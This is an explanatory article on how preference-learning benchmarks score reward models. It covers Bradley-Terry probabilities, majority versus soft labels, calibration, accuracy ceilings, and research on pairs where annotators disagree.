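# Accuracy and calibrated uncertainty in preference-learning benchmarks

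## Preference pairs, reward models and benchmark labels

A preference-learning benchmark tests how well a model predicts which of two AI responses people prefer. The model is usually a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score meant to track human preference. Reward models are typically built from language models, and developers use their scores to train chatbots and to choose among draft answers. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the benchmark labels as preferred.

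Accuracy measures which response the model favoured, but not how strongly. This omission matters little when nearly everyone agrees on the better response, but developers collect preferences largely for questions on which people may disagree. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

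### From prompt to label

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces parts of both responses. One is 356 words long and goes through a numbered list of factors to consider, while the other is 53 words long and amounts to "it depends on the person". Four annotators read each pair in MultiPref. Each picks the better response or declares a tie, and marks any preference as significant or slight.

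Suppose three of the four annotators pick the short necklace answer and one picks the long one. The short answer's vote share is then 0.75. Zhang and colleagues note that the usual next step is to take the majority vote. The dataset then records the short answer as the winner, and this single recorded winner is called a hard label. The label doesn't record the dissenting vote, so the pair looks the same in the dataset as one with a unanimous vote.

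A soft label records the share of votes a response received instead of only which response won. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true preference probability, which can be estimated by averaging several people's votes, each counted as 1 or 0. Rounding the soft label to 0 or 1 gives the hard label, from which the vote share can't be recovered.

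Even the soft label is only an estimate, because four annotators are a small sample. The share of annotators who prefer an answer (the observed share) can differ from the share of the whole population who would prefer it (the true share). If 60% of the population prefers the short answer and each of the four annotators picks one of the two answers, they will split two–two about 35% of the time, and a majority will pick the long answer about 18% of the time.

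Some dataset builders do more than count votes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than 2. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to 0 in the public release but excluded them when training reward models.

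Because the scale has no zero, two scores on opposite sides can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Three such scores that don't all have the same sign average to 1/3 or −1/3, which rounds to 0. So if "disagreed by more than 2" refers to the gap between the highest and lowest score, reward-model training included no pair on which the three retained annotators preferred different responses. Wang and colleagues sensibly dropped the large disagreements, which they took as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone had overlooked something important.

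The strength of a preference also can't simply replace the missing votes. An annotator who answers "much better" is reporting how large the difference seems to them, not how many other people would agree. The two do seem related. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes an audit of HelpSteer3 in which stronger judgments from some annotators went with more agreement from another annotator whose vote was held out. But the audit covered only cases where the remaining annotators already agreed on which response was better, and it did not establish that strength can be treated as a probability.

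### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model gives each response one number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to learn from people who compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They likened it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. For responses A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula is

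$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin. The logistic function σ maps it to the preference probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A margin of 0.41 gives 60%, because 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. A margin of 2.2 gives 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the margin between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward as the probability that a response is correct.

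*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula above. Each response has a fixed underlying value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and always picks the response with the higher total. If the annotator is drawn at random from a population, and the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula gives the exact probability of a vote for A. Under these assumptions, 75% means that three quarters of the population would choose A, so the correct preference probability is the true vote share. Sun and colleagues add that treating the comparison itself as random leads to the same model. In that case, 75% could describe a single judge whose choice varies between repeated comparisons. The formula alone doesn't determine which description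 fits a given pair.

Training fits the rewards to the labels. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

The training procedure adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot:

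| Reward margin | Probability for the favoured response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Now put the necklace pair through this loss. With the hard label "short answer wins", the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and nothing about this one pair stops the model at 75%. With a soft label $\hat p$ and a margin $m$ in favour of the short answer, the loss becomes a weighted average of the two outcomes:

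$$\text{loss} = -\left[\hat p \log \sigma(m) + (1 - \hat p)\log(1 - \sigma(m))\right]$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = \hat p$, so for a vote share of 0.75 the best margin is 1.10, and a larger margin increases the loss. Christiano and colleagues used this form in 2017. They put all the weight on one clip when the person chose it, and half on each when the person called them equally good.

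A reward model can still learn vote shares from hard labels. As Sun and colleagues point out, it typically sees any given response in only one comparison, so it has to generalise from similar pairs. If it trains on a thousand pairs much like the necklace one, each labelled by a single random annotator, about 750 labels will favour the short answer. The model then minimises its average loss by giving the short answer a 75% chance of being preferred. If three people vote on each pair and the majority decides the label, the short answer wins about 84% of the labels, and a model that fits those labels perfectly will overstate how popular short answers are.

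Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) encountered an extreme version of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model instead and always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the gap. They describe the resulting labels as miscalibrated because they omit the gold model's confidence. After their experiments, they rescaled the trained models' scores to fit a set of soft labels.

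### What the scores are for

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's scores replace human judgments while a language model trains. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on all the pairwise comparisons from each ranking. The language model then wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limited how much the language model could exploit errors in the reward model. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more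 than a hundred times larger.

The other use, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score.

Testing a reward model in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, particularly when the test is an entire training run. A benchmark is meant to be a substitute that takes less. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) say that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model will perform in use, and they checked theirs against both uses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling (0.87), but it predicted reinforcement learning results much less reliably. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model stands in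 for what people want, and its accuracy stands in for how useful it will be in training.

### Accuracy, calibration and contested pairs

Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores. A model that scores the labelled winner higher on seven pairs out of ten has an accuracy of 70%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on the annotators whose labels they were trained on and 69.6% on annotators whose labels were not used in training. Both figures are close to the rate at which the training annotators agreed with one another, which was about 73%.

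A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a model might give its favoured response a 70% chance on each of a hundred pairs. If people choose that response on about seventy of them, the model is calibrated at that level. If it had assigned 95% on the same pairs, its accuracy would have been the same, but it would have been badly overconfident.

A pair is contested if its true vote share is not close to 0 or 1. If 55% of people would pick the short necklace answer and 45% the long one, that pair is contested. A pair that offers 56 and 54 as the product of 7 and 8 is not contested. There is no sharp line between the two kinds. Annotators also make mistakes, so a split vote does not always mean that a pair is contested. But Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and a second dataset to taste or vague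 prompts, and relatively few to error.

### Two reasons to predict one half

Suppose a reward model gives the necklace answers equal scores, and so a preference probability of 50%. It may have learned from many similar pairs that people are evenly split between long and short answers. The uncertainty is then about which person will be asked, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. Now suppose the same model gives a 50% probability to each of two translations into a language that hardly appears in its training data. Perhaps 95% of the language's speakers would choose the same translation, but the model cannot predict which one. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data.

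A model that predicts 50% for both kinds of pair is calibrated on both, so a calibration check that uses one vote per pair cannot distinguish them. Among a hundred necklace-like pairs, about fifty votes go to the response listed first. The same is true of a hundred translation-like pairs if the better translation is listed first half the time. Several votes on the *same* pair would distinguish the two cases, because the necklace annotators will split and the speakers of the language will mostly agree, but a majority label removes that information.

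In their 2017 system, Christiano and colleagues roughly separated the model's ignorance from randomness in human answers. They trained several reward predictors on different resamplings of the comparisons and sent people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. If some predictors give a 10% chance that a person will prefer the first option and others give 90%, the average is 50%, but the spread suggests ignorance. If all of them give 50%, the data themselves are more likely to be mixed. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method crude, and it made results worse on some tasks. To account for randomness in human answers, they assumed a fixed 10% chance that the person responds at random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. This allows for annotators' mistakes, but it is the same for every pair, so it can't identify the pairs on which tastes differ.

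So a reward model can pick the right winner but be wrong about how many people agree. It can also be unsure of the winner for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging reward models by their calibration and their behaviour in use as well as by their accuracy on unseen pairs. Benchmarks mostly measure only accuracy. What do current scores reward when people disagree, and what should replace or supplement them?

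## How accuracy treats confidence

Accuracy depends only on which response a model favours, so a benchmark scored by accuracy doesn't reward confident errors or penalise them more than hesitant ones. A model that gives the losing response a 99% chance of winning scores zero on that pair, and so does a model that gives it 51%. If the favoured response wins instead, both models score one.

Multiplying every reward by ten keeps each pair in the same order, so accuracy stays the same. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.41 between two rewards becomes 4.1, which raises the preference probability from 60% to 98%. Dividing every reward by ten lowers a probability of 99% to 61%. Two models that differ only in the scale of their rewards would therefore tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

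Developers also use accuracy to choose between versions of a model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models, saved each one every 20 training steps, and kept the version of each with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. This procedure can't distinguish between two versions that order the pairs equally well, even if one has margins twice as large. Training on hard labels can keep enlarging the margins on pairs the model already orders correctly.

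Malik and colleagues found that a second pass through the training data sometimes helped, although the usual advice is to stop after one. Eight of the eighteen best models they trained were trained with two passes. Accuracy scores can't show whether the second pass also made these models overconfident.

### A pair with a 60:40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the benchmark uses one randomly chosen person's vote as the label. The table compares four forecasts. Squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the person picks the first response, 0 if not), so lower is better.

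| Probability given to the first response | Expected accuracy | Expected squared error | Expected probability given to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.2625 | 0.490 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.248 | 0.502 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.392 | 0.598 |

The forecast of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.0001 when the first response wins and 0.98 when it loses, which happens 40% of the time, so its average error is 0.392. The error for the forecast of 0.45 is at most 0.3025 and averages 0.2625. Squared error therefore ranks 0.45 above 0.99, the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

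The right ranking depends on how the forecast will be used. If a system must show everyone the same response, the 0.99 model is better, because 60 in every 100 people prefer the response it rates higher, while 40 prefer the one the other model rates higher. But if a developer wants to know how divided people are, the 0.45 model is better, because its forecast is off by 15 percentage points and the 0.99 forecast is off by 39.

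Accuracy against majority labels has a weakness even for judging picks, because it takes off one full point for choosing the less popular response whether people split 60:40 or 95:5. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called regret, the extra share of people who disagree with the model's pick compared with the best possible pick. Under regret, the penalty is 0.2 for the 60:40 pair and 0.9 for the 95:5 pair.

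A model can also have perfect accuracy and still predict vote shares poorly. Halpern and colleagues considered an ideal reward model that always picks the majority's choice. If each pick is treated as a prediction that everyone agrees, its squared distance from the vote share is 0.16 on a pair that splits 60:40. They report that ensembles of two to four weaker reward models, each casting a weighted vote, matched the observed vote shares better than this ideal model could. But the comparison puts the single model at a disadvantage because it discards the margins. A single Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.41 would predict a 60% vote share for the majority's choice on that pair.

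### Where indifference becomes pressure

Accuracy by itself doesn't favour exaggeration, but some of the rules and labels used with it push models towards picking a side or overstating their confidence.

Forced choice is the mildest case. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as judges of other models' answers. The prompt told each judge to compare two responses and finish with a verdict of A or B, so a judge that rated them as equal could not report a tie. A reward model outputs a score for each response, so the margin remains available even if the benchmark records only which score was higher.

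Some scoring rules also mark ties as wrong. Ahrabian and colleagues trained some reward models that gave separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. To combine these into one reward, they searched for the weights that put the preferred response strictly ahead on the most pairs. Under this kind of rule, a tie always scores zero, while a coin toss scores half a point on average. But a probability of 0.5001 for the preferred response scores the same as 0.99, so the rule penalises ties but doesn't reward greater confidence. It matters little for most reward models, whose scores are rarely exactly equal, but a judge that rates answers in whole numbers will tie more often.

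Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a related argument about factual questions. Many question-answering benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of someone's birthday has an expected score of 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". Tuning models to do well on such benchmarks therefore favours guessing over admitting doubt.

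The analogy with preference pairs holds only partly. A guessed birthday replaces "I don't know", so the reader never learns of the doubt. Picking the first response on a 60:40 pair does not hide doubt in this way, because it is the best available choice even for a model that knows the exact split. A model could also learn the birthday and stop guessing, but more knowledge would not make annotators agree on the pair. The argument fits best where a judge has to write "A" or "B", because the reader then sees only the verdict.

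Majority labels create a stronger pressure towards overconfidence because they exaggerate the favourite's popularity. This affects training and any score that uses probabilities. If 60% of people prefer the first response in a pair, it wins the majority about 65% of the time with three random voters, 68% with five and 98% with 101. A larger panel identifies the favourite more reliably, but its majority label makes opinion look less divided.

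Replacing accuracy with squared error doesn't fix this if the labels stay the same. When the majority label is certain to be the first response, a forecast of 0.60 for that response has a squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.0001. Halpern and colleagues say that developers of several prominent systems trained only on majority labels and treated the discarded vote shares as noise.

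The charge that confidence earns a reward is literally true of one natural-looking replacement for accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the winner. Unlike accuracy, this score does use the model's confidence. For a forecast $q$ on the 60:40 pair, its expected value is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This expected score rises linearly up to $q = 1$. Forecasting the true share gives an expected score of 0.52, while forecasting 1 gives 0.60. For a general true share $p$, the slope is $2p - 1$, so the highest-scoring forecast is 1 when $p$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. Any score that is linear in the forecast has this problem, because its expected value is either the same for every forecast or highest at 0 or 1.

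Average absolute error against single votes equals one minus the average probability given to the option each voter chose, so the two scores are equivalent. Halpern and colleagues mention absolute error as a possible way to compare predictions with true vote shares. It works for that purpose because the error is zero when the prediction equals the true share. But when votes are sampled at random, the expected error is lowest at the median of the possible outcomes. For the 60:40 pair, the best forecast is therefore 1 against a single vote and 0.5 against the observed share among four voters.

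### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 mark a model

The first RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. According to Ahrabian and colleagues, the pairs fall into four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A model's overall score is the average of its accuracies in the four categories.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the model earns a point if it gives the correct response the highest score. It earns the same point whether that score beats the next highest by 0.01 or by 10. The size of the margins affects the score only in the sixth domain, Ties. Random scoring gets 25% with four responses, compared with 50% with two, and Malik and colleagues chose the format partly to leave more room between chance and the best models.

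The format makes scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 hard to compare. If a model beats any one incorrect response 80% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it beats all three only 51% of the time. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of this drop could come from the format alone, although they present it as a sign of harder data.

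The final score is an unweighted average of the six domains. Instruction following has 160 prompts, while Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, has 495, so each instruction-following prompt affects the final score about three times as much as each Focus prompt. Ties has 102 prompts but accounts for a sixth of the final score.

### How many benchmark pairs are contested

The complaint against accuracy is stronger when a benchmark contains more pairs that people disagree about, because high confidence is justified where nearly everyone agrees.

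RewardBench 2 probably contains few items with subjective labels, by design. Malik and colleagues note that a benchmark built on people's preferences turns subjective judgments into targets for developers, so they chose to test correctness instead. In the instruction-following domain, a program checks whether a response obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". For mathematics, the researchers checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, they kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. They also made the safety domain conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

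These checks verify that an answer is correct, but not that people prefer it. A reader might like a lively paragraph with one stray "u" better than a stilted one with none. Malik and colleagues tried to keep the rule from spoiling the quality of the correct response, but RewardBench 2 doesn't record how many people would choose each response. Its labels can justify high confidence that a response is correct without establishing that 99% of people would vote for it.

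The evidence on the first RewardBench comes from a small recheck by Ahrabian and colleagues, who sampled 50 pairs from those that their ten best models most often got wrong. Senior doctoral students specialising in language processing gave three judgments on each pair, and the majority verdict matched the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50.

This result is more persuasive because the pairs were often missed, and contested pairs and wrong labels should be more common among such pairs. If people had been split 60:40 on all fifty pairs, three-person majorities would have chosen the more popular response only about 65% of the time. If the same share of people favored the more popular response in every pair, that share would have to be about 92% to give a match rate of 98%.

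Still, the recheck counts a two-to-one vote as agreement, and doctoral students in one field may agree with one another more than the public would. Even if five of the fifty pairs were 60:40 pairs and the rest were clear, the recheck would find at most one mismatch about 42% of the time. So it is good evidence against a benchmark full of contested pairs, but it can't rule out that one pair in ten is contested.

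Multimodal RewardBench shows how a benchmark's construction can reduce disagreement. Most of its 5,211 pairs set a correct response against an incorrect one. In 654, both responses are correct or both are incorrect, and the label records which one annotators preferred. After pilot studies, Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, because some annotators had been raising subtle points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the photograph didn't make it clear.

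After the revision, the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. The share of comparisons between two responses on which they did not disagree rose from 63% to 75%. Yasunaga and colleagues then dropped pairs on which all three gave different answers and pairs that the majority called about equal. They kept pairs with a two-to-one majority for one response and recorded only the winner.

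The new instructions may have removed confusion about the task, but they may also have removed real differences in what people care about, since someone who minds small errors was now answering a different question. Either change would raise agreement rates, so we can't tell from the rates how much of each occurred. Narrowing the question is reasonable for a test of correctness, but more doubtful for the 654 preference pairs, where the goal is to predict what people care about.

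### The accuracy ceiling

On contested pairs, even a perfect model gets some single votes wrong. The best it can do on a 60:40 pair is pick the first response and be right 60% of the time. In general, the highest expected accuracy on a pair is the larger of the two vote shares, and the ceiling for a dataset is the average of these:

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{average of } \max(p, 1 - p)$$

If preferences split 60:40 on half the pairs in a dataset and 95:5 on the other half, the highest expected accuracy is 77.5%. A model that reaches it already predicts the more popular option in every pair, so it cannot gain the remaining 22.5 points.

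The accuracy ceiling is different from the rate at which annotators agree. On a pair with a 60:40 split, two random people agree only 52% of the time, but a model that picks the majority choice matches a random person's vote 60% of the time. If every pair had the same split, the 73% agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' training annotators would imply a split of about 84:16 and a ceiling of 84%. If instead 46% of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were split 50:50, agreement would still be 73%, but the ceiling would also be 73%. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the InstructGPT reward models, whose accuracy was also close to 73%, could have improved by 11 points or by almost none.

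Halpern and colleagues report a more direct figure, the average share of annotators who chose the more popular response. It is 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 (a predecessor of HelpSteer3) and 84% for a set of Reddit post summaries. At face value, no model could predict more than 63% of individual votes in MultiPref, or 74% in HelpSteer2, on average, but there are two reasons for caution about these limits.

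Small panels overstate how much people agree. If people overall split 60:40 on a pair, the average majority share is 76% among three voters and 70% among four or five, because the majority share is calculated for whichever response gets more votes, even if it leads by chance. The HelpSteer2 pairs have 3.5 annotators on average. If every annotator picked a side, a dataset made up only of 60:40 pairs would produce a figure of about 74%, which is what Halpern and colleagues report. The true ceiling could therefore be well below 74%.

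The other difficulty is ties, and MultiPref shows how much they can matter. If four annotators each tossed a coin, the average majority share would be 69%, higher than the reported 63%. Halpern and colleagues say they excluded annotations that indicated a tie, but they also list the possible vote shares as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Keeping ties in the denominator could explain both the 63% and the 0.25, because a response with one vote and three ties would then have a share of 0.25. In that case, 63% understates agreement among the annotators who had a preference.

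Published accuracies usually come from yet another selection of pairs. Yasunaga and colleagues, for instance, dropped pairs that most annotators called equal, and leaving out close pairs raises the ceiling. In the dataset with a ceiling of 77.5%, removing every 60:40 pair would raise it to 95%. The ceiling also depends on the labels. If they were the majority preference of the whole population, a perfect model could score 100% on both versions of that dataset. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible result or far below it, depending on which pairs the researchers kept and whose votes they used as labels.

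The preference pairs in Multimodal RewardBench pose this problem. Llama 3.2 90B, an open model, scored 62% overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 72%. On the preference pairs, all three scored about 68%, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 69%. A ceiling just above 69% would produce scores this close together, but so would a weakness that all four models share. The individual votes on each pair would help distinguish the two explanations.

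## What reward models predict when annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual annotators' votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and used them to test whether reward models are less confident on pairs that annotators disagree on. Standard reward models were mostly no less confident on those pairs.

### How often annotators disagree, and why

The HelpSteer2 votes cover about 12,000 pairs of responses, including some that the dataset's builders left out of the public version because the annotators disagreed too much. Three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between a person's two ratings as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the preferences were slight.

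By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge. In a smaller group (11% and 15%, respectively), each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

One dissenter among four annotators can be enough to count a pair in the 39%, so the figure doesn't mean that opinion is close to even on that many pairs. If every annotator picks a side, four votes will be split on 84% of pairs where opinion is 60:40, but also on 19% of pairs where it is 95:5. A dataset containing only 88:12 pairs would have split votes on about 40% of them. The smaller group is better evidence of real division, since it includes only pairs with strong feelings on both sides.

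To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
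| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One of the vague prompts was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a server and the other printed a database command prompt, which are both reasonable readings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. That figure is based on the researchers' own judgments about why other people voted as they did, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair of responses can also differ in length and contain an error that only some annotators noticed.

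Some of the disagreement between annotators could be noise. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is. On MultiPref, it rated most annotators as highly reliable but a sizeable minority as less reliable. Those annotators may have been careless, but because the method infers reliability from votes, it can also give a low rating to a careful annotator with unusual tastes.

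Some of the disagreement also depends on who votes. Two of the four votes on each MultiPref pair come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups on pairs where each was unanimous and still found substantial disagreement between them. Yet both groups gave the same ranking of the six language models that wrote the responses. The small number of models helps explain this, because the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

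### Confidence on agreed, tied and diverging pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, separately on each dataset. They trained some on majority labels and others on individual votes, with each vote as a separate example. They then measured how strongly each model favoured one response on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For a Bradley-Terry model, this was the probability it gave to the response it scored higher, so it is at least 50% even when the model is unsure.

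Two useful reference points for the diverging pairs are the model's confidence on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice (agreed preferences) and its confidence on pairs that most annotators called a tie (agreed ties).

| Bradley-Terry model | Test pairs | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on all votes | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
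| Trained on majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on all votes | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The models were less confident on ties, so they had learned something about when people are indifferent. But Zhang and colleagues report that models were about as confident when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every vote.

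"Similar" is too strong for at least one of their models, which learned to predict HelpSteer2's average ratings instead of comparisons. The mean gap between its ratings of the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties, and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between. But the gap rose to 1.34 on the pairs with significant preferences on both sides, so the model separated the responses more widely where people disagreed more strongly. This is possibly because such pairs contain very different responses, such as a refusal and a full answer, and a model that has learned to favour one of those styles will produce a large margin.

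Training on all votes instead of majority labels reduced confidence, as expected from the loss function. On MultiPref, it did so almost uniformly. The margin corresponding to the average probability fell from 1.32 to 0.71 on agreed preferences and from 0.66 to 0.32 on agreed ties, roughly as if every reward had been halved. Such rescaling can improve overall calibration, but it keeps the pairs in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve resolution, which is how far a model's predictions separate pairs with different vote shares.

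### Detecting diverging pairs

To test this separation directly, Zhang and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well each model identified pairs with significantly diverging preferences. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect detection scores 1.

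For a Bradley-Terry model, the natural sign of division is a small margin. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean describes how good people find the response on average, and the standard deviation describes how much they differ. A person's preference depends on the difference between the two rewards, which follows a normal distribution:

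$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to like or dislike similar responses together. During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ based on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They treated a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the bell curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who choose that label, and training brings these predictions closer to the actual shares.

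Suppose two responses have equal means and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts 28% ties, 22% slight preferences each way and 14% significant preferences each way. If both are 0.2, it predicts 92% ties. A Bradley-Terry model gives a margin of zero and a preference probability of 50% in both cases, although people feel strongly about the responses in the first case and hardly care in the second.

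To flag diverging pairs, Zhang and colleagues computed

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where a low value suggests division. They tuned the weight λ on 500 separate examples.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
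| Mean and variance, earlier version | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way rating classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels and the new mean-and-variance model were almost equally accurate, at 0.663 and 0.664. But the Bradley-Terry model did no better than chance at identifying diverging pairs (0.458), while the mean-and-variance model scored 0.615. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on which response has the higher mean, whatever the standard deviations are.

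On HelpSteer2, the best detector of divisive responses was a classifier that predicts how likely a response is to receive each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. The classifier had the highest AUROC but a lower accuracy than either Bradley-Terry model, so choosing a model by accuracy would mean rejecting it.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fully explain these results. A model that had learned the true vote shares would give smaller margins to contested pairs than to clear ones, so it would score well above 0.5 against agreed preferences. Agreed ties are harder to tell apart from contested pairs, because a small margin can mean either that annotators were indifferent or that they were divided. If the comparison group included agreed ties, the Bradley-Terry models would have wrongly flagged many of them.

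The mean-and-variance model also learned from richer labels, which included ties and the strength of each preference, while the Bradley-Terry loss uses only which response won. The earlier version in the table, from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), also predicts variances but ignores ties and preference strength. It did much worse on both measures on MultiPref, so the richer labels may account for much of the gain.

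The small test set also makes the AUROCs imprecise. If 11% of the 500 MultiPref test pairs had significant preferences on both sides, as in the full dataset, the models had only about 55 such pairs to identify, and the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.04. An AUROC of 0.458 would then be indistinguishable from guessing, but the gap of 0.16 between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.10 on HelpSteer2 could more easily be due to chance.

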